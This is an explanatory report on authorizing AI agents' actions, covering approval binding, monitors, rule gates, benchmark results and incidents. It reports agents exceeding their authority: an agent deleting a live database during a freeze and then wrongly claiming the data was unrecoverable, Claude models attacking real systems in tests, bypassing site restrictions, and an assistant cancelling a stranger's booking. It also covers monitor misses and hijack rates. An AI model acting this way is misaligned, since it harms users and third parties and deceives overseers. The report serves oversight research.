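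The full design is harder to build when one service stores approvals and another stores tickets, because they can't act in a single step. In that case, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permission. If the permission lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of a common time, the ticket service may accept it up to τ + 2ε seconds after issue. With a ten-second permission and clocks up to half a second off, the ticket service may still accept the permission up to 11 seconds after issue, even if a manager has since withdrawn the approval.

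The checks add less than a millisecond on average to an operation that takes about 50. Unnecessary refusals are a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, one succeeded and 15 failed, because the first change gave the record a new version. If a person had approved all 16 changes, they would have to review 15 of them again. Tying approvals to the whole record also blocked some changes when only a field the agent hadn't read was different. This is another instance of the always/never problem, because legitimate changes fail more often as approvals depend on more facts.

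### Can an agent keep track of its own authority?

These checks would matter less if agents reliably noticed when an approval had lapsed. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often each agent then finished the task without authority when the service it used made no check of its own. Each count is out of 36 runs unless marked otherwise.

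| Model | No signal of the change | Agent received a notice | Agent could look up the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's servers refused some of the requests.

The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because the agent could not see 22 of the 36 changes. Its ordinary tools could have revealed the other 14, yet in those cases four of the models still finished without authority 8 to 13 times, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 6 of 11 runs.

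The three strongest models nearly always stopped when they received a notice of the change. Only GPT-5.6 Sol regularly checked the status on its own, doing so after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, compared with 12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The owner can also withdraw the approval after the agent's last check, so the service still has to check it.

When the service did check, no unauthorized change went through. This was certain in advance because the service and the scoring used the same rule, so the agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models fixed software bugs, and the owner withdrew permission to publish to the live version without telling them. The agents published to the live version in all 12 runs without the check and in none of the 12 runs with it. In 11 of the runs with the check, they followed their instructions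 and published to a test version that had its own approval.

All 12 unauthorized releases contained code that passed its tests, so a score based only on finished work would count them as successes. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. It gave full marks to changes made after the customer's permission had ended, because it checks only the final state of the database.

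### What the proofs cover

Santos-Grueiro also proved 139 theorems about the design in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. In the model these theorems describe, every change the service makes has one complete and valid justification at that moment, and nobody can use a single-use permission twice. Twenty of the theorems are counterexamples that show where a check or an assumption is no longer enough. One shows that an incomplete policy can let a forbidden change through even when the service enforces the policy perfectly.

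The proofs show that the rule is sound. They don't cover the Python program that implements it, recovery after a crash, or whether a company's policy lists every fact that matters.

### Showing the approver the real action

An action that exactly matches its approval can still do harm if the approver saw a false description of it. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval commits to exactly the action that follows.

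European payment rules require the code a customer enters for a remote payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, so that changing either makes the code invalid. A permissive action link (PAL) code, by contrast, unlocks a nuclear weapon without specifying a target.

The design that Kodathala and colleagues built works like this:

1. The agent sends its proposed tool call to a gateway on a separate machine.
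2. The gateway puts the call into a standard form and computes a *digest*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes.
3. The gateway builds an approval card from the call itself and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation by the agent appears in a box labeled as untrusted.
4. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest.
5. The gateway carries out its stored copy of the call, once. If the agent sends a different version, the digests don't match and nothing runs.

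To test the card, the researchers used 15 language models as approvers. In the blind-copy example, all 15 approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which left out the extra recipient, but refused when they saw the card. Across 23 harmful requests, the share they caught rose from 30% to 98% with the card.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests when working from the card, compared with none when working from the description. Most of those refusals were about placeholder text that the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the figure would be about 2%.

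No people took part, so it's unknown how much the card would help a human approver. The researchers simulated five kinds of approver. When the agent lied about its action, a careful approver, who compared the screen with the task, let through 54% of attacks with the agent's description and 3% with the card. For a trusting approver, who believed the agent's explanation whenever it was visible, the card made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the rate to 5%. The 15 models did about equally well with and without the explanation. Some people may well behave like the trusting approver, so leaving the explanation off the first screen seems safer.

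The separate phone had no measurable benefit. A card on the agent's own computer gave the same result in 137 of 140 comparisons, and a different feature explained the differences in the other three. But none of the tests involved an attacker who could alter that computer's screen, which is the main case where a phone should help.

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten software frameworks for building or running AI agents. They could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. Three tied the approval to what would run, one did so only partly, and four allowed what would run to be changed after it was approved. Developers can add the missing protection themselves, but those who only turn on the approval step may not realize it's missing.

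### When every step is allowed but the total is not

Accurate cards and strict binding don't help with the thirty payments, because each one is exactly what it appears to be. Catching the problem requires a record of the earlier payments. In 22 of 60 runs in *Local Allow, Global Deny* by Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), an agent exceeded a cumulative limit on what the user had consented to. A guard that tracked the total eliminated the problem.

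Information can add up in the same way. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) split protected material into pieces that each passed their own review. Forbidden results went through 86% of the time, and reviewing the pieces together reduced this to zero without blocking authorized work. The researchers designed the pieces to pass, so the 86% doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice.

Adding up isn't always enough, because the danger may depend on where a file came from, as with the file of raw invoices in Hossain and colleagues' study. Their monitor records which files went into each new file, and the new file inherits the history of all of them. Before the file leaves, the monitor compares that history with the user's original restriction and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown".

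The approval screen then quotes the restriction in the user's own words, gives the exact action, and states the combined consequence in a sentence or two, with links to the supporting records. This screen did best in the study of 80 volunteers, but for violations that depended on several intermediate steps, it did no better than a list of the same facts in time order. People approved 7 of 30 such violations with each screen.

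The monitor did better as an automatic gate that blocked both violations and unknowns. Across two small open models, it cut runs with unsafe effects from 110 of 240 to 13, while completed harmless jobs fell only from 214 of 240 to 206. But it needs a full record of what the agent did. When some events were missing, the share of cumulative violations it detected fell from 86% to 64%.

Pandey and colleagues prove that some violations cannot be detected by a monitor that checks one run at a time, unless the monitor also raises false alarms. Their example is a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free but must not reveal why the user is busy. Suppose the user has the same free times in two different weeks, but is busy on Monday with an ordinary meeting in the first week and a confidential interview in the second. The assistant offers Tuesday in the first week and Thursday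 in the second. Neither offer breaks a rule by itself, because both days are free in both weeks. A monitor would have to compare the two offers to see that the secret reason influenced the choice.

Each of these two runs is acceptable by itself, so a monitor that checks each run separately and raises no false alarms has to pass both. A smarter model wouldn't change this. Nine language models approved almost all the steps when they judged them one at a time, but flagged the problem when they were shown both runs together.

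A company can compare runs, but this gives only statistical evidence, because the choices of an assistant that picks times at random will also vary from week to week. Or the company can accept false alarms, for instance by stopping the assistant from sending anything after it has read the private reasons, though this would make it a poor scheduling assistant.

### Fixed rules outside the model

*Pre-action authorization* puts a check between the model and its tools. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a version in which a program intercepts each tool call and compares it with a signed list of what the agent may do. The program refuses the call if the list is no longer active or doesn't include that kind of action, if no rule covers the action, or if an amount or recipient is outside the limits. The check doesn't use a language model, so the same request always gets the same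 answer. It typically takes 53 milliseconds.

Uchibeke tested this on a banking agent that participants tried to talk into making unauthorized transfers. They succeeded in 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) under a permissive policy and in none of 879 under a restrictive one.

The zero is limited evidence because the paper describes the restrictive policy as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit. In the notation of the small model, P(m) contained no transfers. The test shows that the gate still blocked transfers, as intended, after participants had persuaded the AI model. It doesn't show whether a policy that let customers pay their bills would also have stopped fraud.

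Participants chose which version to attack, so the comparison wasn't randomized. Uchibeke also founded the company that runs the system. The program judged each call alone, so a series of small payments could exceed an overall limit. The specification allows a request to be sent to a person for approval, but Uchibeke's own implementation didn't support this yet, so companies that needed it had to build it into their own applications.

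After a rule check approves an action, the system still has to give the agent the power to carry it out. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide this process into four steps. The system makes a decision about one fully specified action, records the conditions attached to it, issues a single-use *execution grant*, and checks the conditions again when the agent uses the grant. Changing even one digit of a payment makes it a new action that needs a new decision. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant succeeded.

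### Conditions that a good score cannot offset

A checker that looks at several risks can add them up and block the action if the total is too high. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) takes an example from a software vendor's introductory documentation, which weights three risks at 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 and blocks a message at a total of 0.6. If a message is 85% likely to be a request for someone's password and carries no other risks, its total is 0.45 × 0.85 ≈ 0.38, so it gets through.

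The alternative is to make every condition mandatory, so that the system blocks an action unless it can confirm that all of them are met. Of 63 cases that should have been blocked, the vendor's example settings let through 56, while the mandatory conditions let through none.

The comparison is a bit unfair to scores, because a better threshold fixes the problem. Zabolotnii proves that when each risk is either present (1) or absent (0), the score makes the same decisions as mandatory conditions if and only if the threshold is above zero and no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25. With a threshold in that range, any single risk blocks the action. With a threshold of 0.3, an action with only the third risk would score 0.25 and pass. So a score is as strict as mandatory conditions only if a good result on one risk cannot offset a bad result on another.

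Neither the mandatory conditions nor a tuned score helps with a risk that no detector measures. A language model that hadn't seen the detectors wrote 124 new cases, 79 of them harmful by its own labels. The mandatory conditions and the best-tuned score missed the same 35 harmful cases. Zabolotnii attributes 19 of these to the test setup, to harmless placeholder passwords or to problems outside the detectors' scope, which leaves 16 real gaps. For a company that already has a sensible threshold, finding such gaps would do more good than changing how it combines the detectors' results.

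### What the designs take for granted

These protections all depend on the services that issue approvals. A digital signature shows who made a statement, but not that the statement is true. If an approval service records the wrong version of a ticket, commit-time authorization can accept a change that nobody authorized. Kodathala and colleagues' security proofs also fail if an agent can register itself as the approver. In a small company, one administrator may run the approval service, write the policy and operate the agent. A mistake by that person can make several of the five checks pass wrongly at once.

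The checks must also cover every route to the effect. OpenCode's planning configuration, for example, left one open. This is a strong reason to put the check in the service that owns the record, since every route passes through it. That works well for a ticket or a bank balance, but less well for secrets, because a service can't take back information it has already disclosed.

Someone also has to write down which facts and combinations of calls matter. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested rule-based checks on agents' tool calls and found that combinations were harder to judge than single calls. The effort also shifted from running the checks to writing the rules.

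Finally, the approver has to understand the card. They may notice a stranger's address in an email but not understand a changed setting in a long configuration file, even if the card shows it accurately. A large number of requests adds to the danger. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent that kept asking got a harmful action approved 45% to 60% of the time, despite limits on how often it could ask, and the gateway then carried out exactly what the card had shown.

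## Do AI agents stay within the authority they are given?

A company could use fewer gates if its agents reliably stayed within their authority on their own. The results of two studies from late 2026 seem to conflict on this. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found that in 19.2% of test runs, agents did something their user hadn't authorized. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested three models on 100 refusals each, and no model carried out a refused action.

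### Tasks made from real failures

Zhang and colleagues collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond what its user had asked for. For each, they recorded the user's instruction, what would count as finishing the job, and which actions the instruction didn't authorize. They then created 242 more tasks by varying the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation, for a total of 286.

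In one task, the user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the correct fix but exceeds its authority by posting sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

The test environment did not block unauthorized actions, and the agent could always finish its task without them. It could also ask a simulated user, who refused any unauthorized action the agent proposed. A language model then judged the logs, and it agreed with a human about authorization in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

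The researchers ran each of the 286 tasks with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, in three *harnesses*, for a total of 6,864 runs. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and connects it to tools.

| Model | Finished the task | Exceeded authority | At low effort | At high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.7% | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.1% | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% |
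| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.1% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% |

With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority less often and Claude Sonnet 5 did so more often, so the overall rate barely changed. The average rate was similar in all three harnesses, from 18.1% to 19.7%, but the rate for a single model could vary considerably between them. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's. A company that tests a model in one product therefore can't assume the same rate in another.

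### Finishing the job is a separate result

Agents exceeded their authority about as often when they finished the task (1,209 of 6,327 runs, or 19.1%) as when they didn't (106 of 537, or 19.7%). In one unfinished run, the user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash for a quarterly target figure in its workspace. The agent searched elsewhere, read a private finance file and ran out of steps without an answer.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3 completed tasks at nearly the same rate, but GLM 5.3 exceeded its authority about one and a half times as often.

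The agents weren't clearly more careful when an unauthorized action would directly cause harm, such as a financial loss or a privacy breach. In matched pairs of tasks, they took the action 17.9% of the time when it would cause such harm and 20.8% when it wouldn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Ordinary temptations, such as an urgent-looking item next to the ones the user mentioned or a shortcut that saves several steps, led to unauthorized actions 23.5% of the time, compared with 17.6% for instructions that an attacker had planted.

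Agents exceeded their authority in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have helped, or agents may have asked more on tasks where they were already being careful. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both consulted the user and exceeded its authority, it asked only after its first unauthorized action.

The failures tended to recur. The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times in each of the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness, and 24% of these sets of three contained at least one violation. If every run had an independent 19% chance of a violation, the figure would be

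1 − 0.81³ ≈ 47%.

Different agents apparently have trouble with different tasks, and a company could find many of its agent's problem tasks by testing it on the company's own work.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. This conclusion is too strong for everyday use, because the researchers built the tasks from known failures, included a temptation to overstep in each, and did not block any unauthorized actions. But they counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed in advance, so they may have missed others.

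### The same case, approved and refused

Deng and colleagues tested agents in simulated customer service for an online shop. They took 100 situations in which an agent needed a person's decision, such as whether to cancel an order, and ran each one twice per model from the same starting point. The person's answer was "approve" in one run and "reject" in the other. They then checked the shop's records instead of relying on what the agent said it had done.

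The test needs both approved and refused cases because an agent that never acted would score perfectly on the refused ones, and an agent that always acted would score perfectly on the approved ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100 of its approved cases, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96. None of the three carried out a refused action.

With 100 refusals per model, the true rate of unauthorized actions after a refusal could still be as high as 3.7%. But the agents also avoided the refused action in 72 cases where the researchers added pressure, for example by making a shipment urgent or leaving an older, broader permission in the conversation. In those cases, they still finished the other work they were allowed to do.

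In most of the seven unfinished approvals, the agent asked again about something the person had already approved. One of these questions was reasonable, because the agent had found a price difference and asked whether the customer would accept it.

### Why an explicit "no" works better

A refusal identifies the action, so the agent only has to recognize that action and not take it. In Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to work out the limit because they had deliberately left out any text warning against the unauthorized action.

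Even the people and models scoring the runs sometimes disagreed about the limit of an agent's authority. In one task, the user asked an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human reviewer thought this went beyond the request, but the AI judge thought it was useful context.

Comparing the studies isn't a clean test of this explanation, because Deng and colleagues used different models and only retail work, and their agents had to deal with a decision that a person had just made. Rerunning Zhang and colleagues' tasks with the forbidden action named in the instruction would be a better test. The closest existing evidence is Yang and colleagues' finding that agents proposed nothing outside their limits once the request stated its scope.

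A clear refusal also has to reach the part of the system that acts. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool that links apps and AI models into automated processes. In 4 of the 59 workflows they could compare, the protected action went ahead after the person clicked "reject". Three of the four sent or published something without checking the answer, and the fourth recorded the rejected item as "Approved". The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps were easy to interpret, so the proportion may differ in other workflows.

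Software for building agents had similar faults. When a user withdrew approval for a bank transfer, a framework called Agno carried out the old transfer before processing the new message, in all four test cases for each model. Another framework, CrewAI, had the opposite fault. After certain pauses, it lost track of half the approved actions (336 of 672), although all 672 refusals remained in effect. Both faults were in the surrounding software, so using a model that follows instructions better wouldn't fix them.

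### An order given only in words

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to his posts on X, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored. It also said that it had panicked, but a language model's account of its own motives is weak evidence. The deletion was possible because the freeze existed only in the conversation and the agent still had the power to change the live database. In the small model, this means the deletion was still in P(m).

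Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and said this should never have been possible. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, and said it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

Lemkin's order was explicit, so the incident makes the refusals in Deng and colleagues' study less reassuring. But a freeze is a general order that has to last through a long session, while each refusal in the study concerned one action that the agent had just proposed. The models in the study were also more than a year newer.

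### A gate that people wrongly believed was closed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open.

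The outcomes varied:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into other organizations' accounts, but stopped when it realized that they were real.
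- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Anthropic now attributes the behavior partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September it concluded that this explanation had given too much weight to the models' own statements.

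In the experiments, researchers restarted a model partway through its log and edited what it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real barely changed what Mythos 5 did, although it more often acknowledged that it might cause harm. It stopped only when those signs were unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had already recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it attacked much less often.

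None of the original instructions specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. "You have no internet access" was a false description of the environment, and it didn't cover what a model should do if a connection worked. The experiment with Opus 4.7 suggests that a stated limit would have helped that model, but Mythos 5's persistence makes it doubtful that a stated limit alone would have been enough.

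Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as planned. It has since secured its test environments, increased monitoring and set requirements for partners that test unreleased models without the usual safeguards. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating, this time correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know how often they would act this way on real systems.

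Anthropic also checked whether its automatic safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Auto mode's classifier would have blocked two of them. A monitor that read the models' reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. This miss supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier.

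### Restrictions that agents worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less serious behavior on real websites. Claude reached data that a site had restricted to people who had an access token or had paid a fee. It also got around limits in its own tool for reading web pages. In these cases the agent found a way around a technical restriction, as OpenCode could in its planning configuration.

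The report also describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Submitting the form seems to belong with the cases that had no gate, since the report doesn't describe any restriction Claude had to get past.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This limit is much less selective than a rule about particular sites, but an agent has far fewer ways to get around it.

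Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were significantly less severe than the break-ins. It withheld the organizations' names at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names makes it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgment.

### No gate at all

An Australian asked an AI assistant to book a popular morning class at his gym. The assistant found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed, according to the ABC News report quoted in Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

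Andrew was also fourth on the waiting list for a class that week, and asked whether it was possible to move to the top. He may have been asking only whether it could be done, but the assistant tried canceling the reservation of the person in first place, and it worked. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the assistant's message to him, which said, "So you've moved from #4 to #3 already."

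Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) explains that the booking system had no safeguard to stop one customer from canceling another's place. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses. He asked the assistant to put the other person back, but it couldn't, Information Age reported.

ASD, the Australian government's cybersecurity and signals intelligence agency, treated the case as an example of goal misalignment (ASD, 2026). The agent achieved what the user had asked for, but in a way the user hadn't explicitly approved and the agent couldn't reverse.

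A prompt asking Andrew to approve the cancellation might have prevented it. But Andrew had no right to give up a stranger's place, so his approval wouldn't have made the cancellation legitimate. The gym's booking system should have checked whose reservation it was, regardless of what Andrew or the assistant requested.

### Are the incidents a biased sample?

A collection of incidents can prove that a kind of failure happens, but it can't show how often, because people write about an agent that deletes a database and hardly anyone writes about one that considers it and decides against it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their 44 original cases may reflect which failures people document and share, and their other 242 tasks are variations on those cases.

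Reports can also undercount failures, because people don't report the ones they never notice. Anthropic found the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 test records in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million records found no other cases as severe.

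The failure rate depends heavily on which occasions people count, including those when nothing went wrong. The first three break-ins involved six test runs among those 141,000 records, a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. That rate is much higher, at 21%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%.

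Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. All 43 runs used the same model, while the 141,000 records came from a much wider range of tests. The 21% is close to Zhang and colleagues' 19.2% only by coincidence, since the first figure comes from hacking exercises and the second mostly from office work and errands.

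Neither figure gives the rate at which an ordinary company's agent exceeds its authority. To estimate that, the company would have to record every time its agent reached a limit, including the times it stopped. The 300 refusals that Deng and colleagues report are a small record of this kind, for one simulated shop.

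## Should AI agents need separate human authorization for higher-consequence actions?

A company has to decide which of its agent's actions need a person's permission, usually without knowing how often the agent would go wrong. Companies and researchers defend four answers:

- A person should authorize every act that is irreversible or has far-reaching effects.
- An automatic checker should replace most human approvals.
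- A person should set limits in advance, and software should enforce them.
- Developers should withhold some powers from agents altogether.

Most of these defenders hold more than one of the four views. Anthropic, for example, argues for automatic checking but wants people to review the riskiest changes.

### A person for every irreversible act

If an agent edits the wrong file, its user can usually restore the old version. But if it publishes a secret, the user can't undo the disclosure once someone has read it, so only a check beforehand helps. For this reason, AWS advises requiring a person's approval for high-risk and irreversible actions. Anthropic gives similar advice about high-stakes changes to live systems, because its automatic checker reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it.

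Some of auto mode's most enthusiastic users keep a few approvals for themselves. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies for *Running auto mode in production*, a post on Anthropic's blog. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding, but when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he checks each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen, at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve emails and other messages to people. Chad Kunsman, at the business software company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when an agent works on live infrastructure.

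Anthropic published these interviews to promote auto mode, so the praise in them is weak evidence. The exceptions are more informative, because these engineers dislike approval prompts but still think some are worthwhile.

Defenders of human authorization can also set a high standard for what counts as an approval. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) quotes a standard Asaro proposed in 2012, under which people who authorize lethal force need enough time to deliberate, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the decision. Someone who answers prompts all afternoon rarely meets that standard. On this view, very few actions should need human approval, and people should take their time over each one. Anthropic's tester study, which hid one dangerous command among many routine ones, is therefore much stronger evidence against requiring approval for every action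 than against requiring it for a few important ones.

### An automatic checker for most actions

One argument for automatic checking is that when software keeps interrupting people, they approve requests without reading them or turn the checks off. Anthropic reports that permission fatigue was pushing engineers at Gusto toward skipping checks entirely. A company that rejects a classifier because it falls short of an ideal reviewer may end up with no check at all.

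Anthropic describes three actions that its classifier blocked inside the company:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to stop programs across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips.
- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account.

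An attentive person might have stopped all three, but few people are still attentive late in a long session.

Some of the clearest evidence that a checker helps against attackers comes from tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that Anthropic, a competitor, commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Attempts to hijack the model succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex's Full Access mode and 5.83% of the time with Codex's reviewing agent, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer, which could do better or worse.

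Automatic checking also saves time. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, though these teams may already have been the heaviest users of agents.

### Limits set in advance and enforced by software

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues for fixed limits in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He says companies should treat a capable model like an employee with access to important systems, who might make a mistake or come under someone else's control. They should therefore separate "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". In his view, the controls on what a model can access and do must be outside the model, and an authorized person should always be able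 to stop it mid-task.

Nadella supports using models to test one another, but warns that a company could end up with one opaque model monitoring another, which is an objection to relying on a classifier alone. Microsoft sells software for managing identities and permissions, so it would profit if companies took this advice, but the argument doesn't depend on whose software they buy.

Microsoft has also drafted a code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the models must stay strictly within the bounds their operators request and must not expand their own goals. If a model delegates work to another agent, that agent must follow limits at least as strict. Models must also accept shutdown by authorized people. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Microsoft was not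 yet training models on the draft in September. The company planned a revised version for late 2026 to guide its models from 2027.

A code like this describes how a model should behave, so by Nadella's own argument it can't replace outside controls. It can complement them, since a model trained to respect limits should trigger the gate less often.

For weapons, Devitt proposes an *advance control directive*, modeled on the documents in which patients say what care they want if they can no longer decide. The commander first works through possible situations in simulation, slowing down systems that act too fast for people to follow and speeding up those too slow to hold their attention. The directive then sets out the authorized missions, the conditions for using the system, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, who is responsible for which functions, and what records the system must keep.

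A manager could prepare a directive for a refund agent in the same way. Before letting it work overnight, she could run last month's requests through a test version and study the cases where it nearly paid the wrong person. She could then set a maximum amount, a list of permitted accounts and an expiry date. She would still be authorizing the refunds, but in advance, when she has time to think.

### Powers that agents should not have

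Withholding a power from an agent avoids relying on an authorization gate that could fail. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They rank agents by how control is divided between people and the system. When a model calls a single tool, people determine which functions run. A multi-step agent chooses which functions to run, when and how, but people determine which functions exist. A fully autonomous agent can write and run new code, and the system controls everything.

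Mitchell and colleagues think developers should stop short of that last level, because an agent with complete freedom to create and run code could override human control. The other kinds of gate, such as approval screens, classifiers and spending limits, are all software too, so an agent that can change any software can change them. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

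It's unclear which products this would rule out. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy in their text as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and running new code. Ordinary coding agents are already fully autonomous by the table's definition, but a coding agent in a well-built sandbox is not fully autonomous by the text's. The text's narrower definition is easier to defend, and it comes close to Nadella's view that companies should contain agents from the start.

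The paper's evidence also better supports the claim that risk rises with autonomy than any claim about how much it rises. Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, product marketing and news, then considered how greater autonomy affects values such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. They found both benefits and risks, and think agents that leave people some control balance the two better than fully autonomous ones.

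Companies already withhold some powers from their AI systems. Microsoft's draft forbids its models to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, whatever a user or operator wants. Claude Code's hard deny on sending secrets outside is milder because it restricts only the agent, and the user can still run the command personally.

### When does a gate pay for itself?

The disagreement between human authorization and automatic checking is partly about cost. A gate pays for itself when

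p × c × L > k,

where p is the share of requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests the gate catches, L is the average loss from a harmful action, and k is the cost of checking one request.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and each check costs $1. That is roughly what 33 seconds of reading costs for someone paid $110 an hour. The result depends heavily on what the person reads:

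| What the person reads | Share harmful | Share caught | Average loss at which a $1 check breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request, at the testers' catch rate | 1 in 1,000 | 13.6% | About $7,400 |
| Every request, at a high catch rate | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | About $1,100 |
| Only requests that a classifier flags | 18% | 13.6% | About $41 |
| Only requests that the classifier allows | About 1 in 9,000 | 5.2% | About $175,000 |

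The last two rows use the classifier's error rates from Anthropic's tests. The $41 figure compares asking a person with letting the flagged action run. If flagged actions would otherwise be blocked, the only benefit of asking a person would be to let harmless ones run, which the $41 figure doesn't measure.

Asking a person about every request isn't worth it if a mistake would cost $500, even at a 90% catch rate. But if a mistake would cost $1 million, even the testers' poor catch rate would save an average of $136 per request. So automatic checking can be right for most actions and human authorization for a few. Kunsman described the same trade-off to Vorwerck, saying he weighs the time saved against what the agent could get wrong and "how catastrophic that would be".

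This simple version ignores wrong refusals. If the gate refuses a share f of harmless requests, and each wrong refusal costs D, the test becomes

p × c × L > k + (1 − p) × f × D.

With the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' study, people caught 75.8% of unsafe requests but refused 14.2% of harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe and each check costs $1, checking breaks even when an unsafe request would cause a loss of about $1,300, assuming wrong refusals cost nothing. If each wrong refusal costs $50 in lost work, the break-even loss rises to about $10,700. A company can therefore easily lose money by making reviewers more suspicious, even if they catch more unsafe requests.

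### What the cost test leaves out

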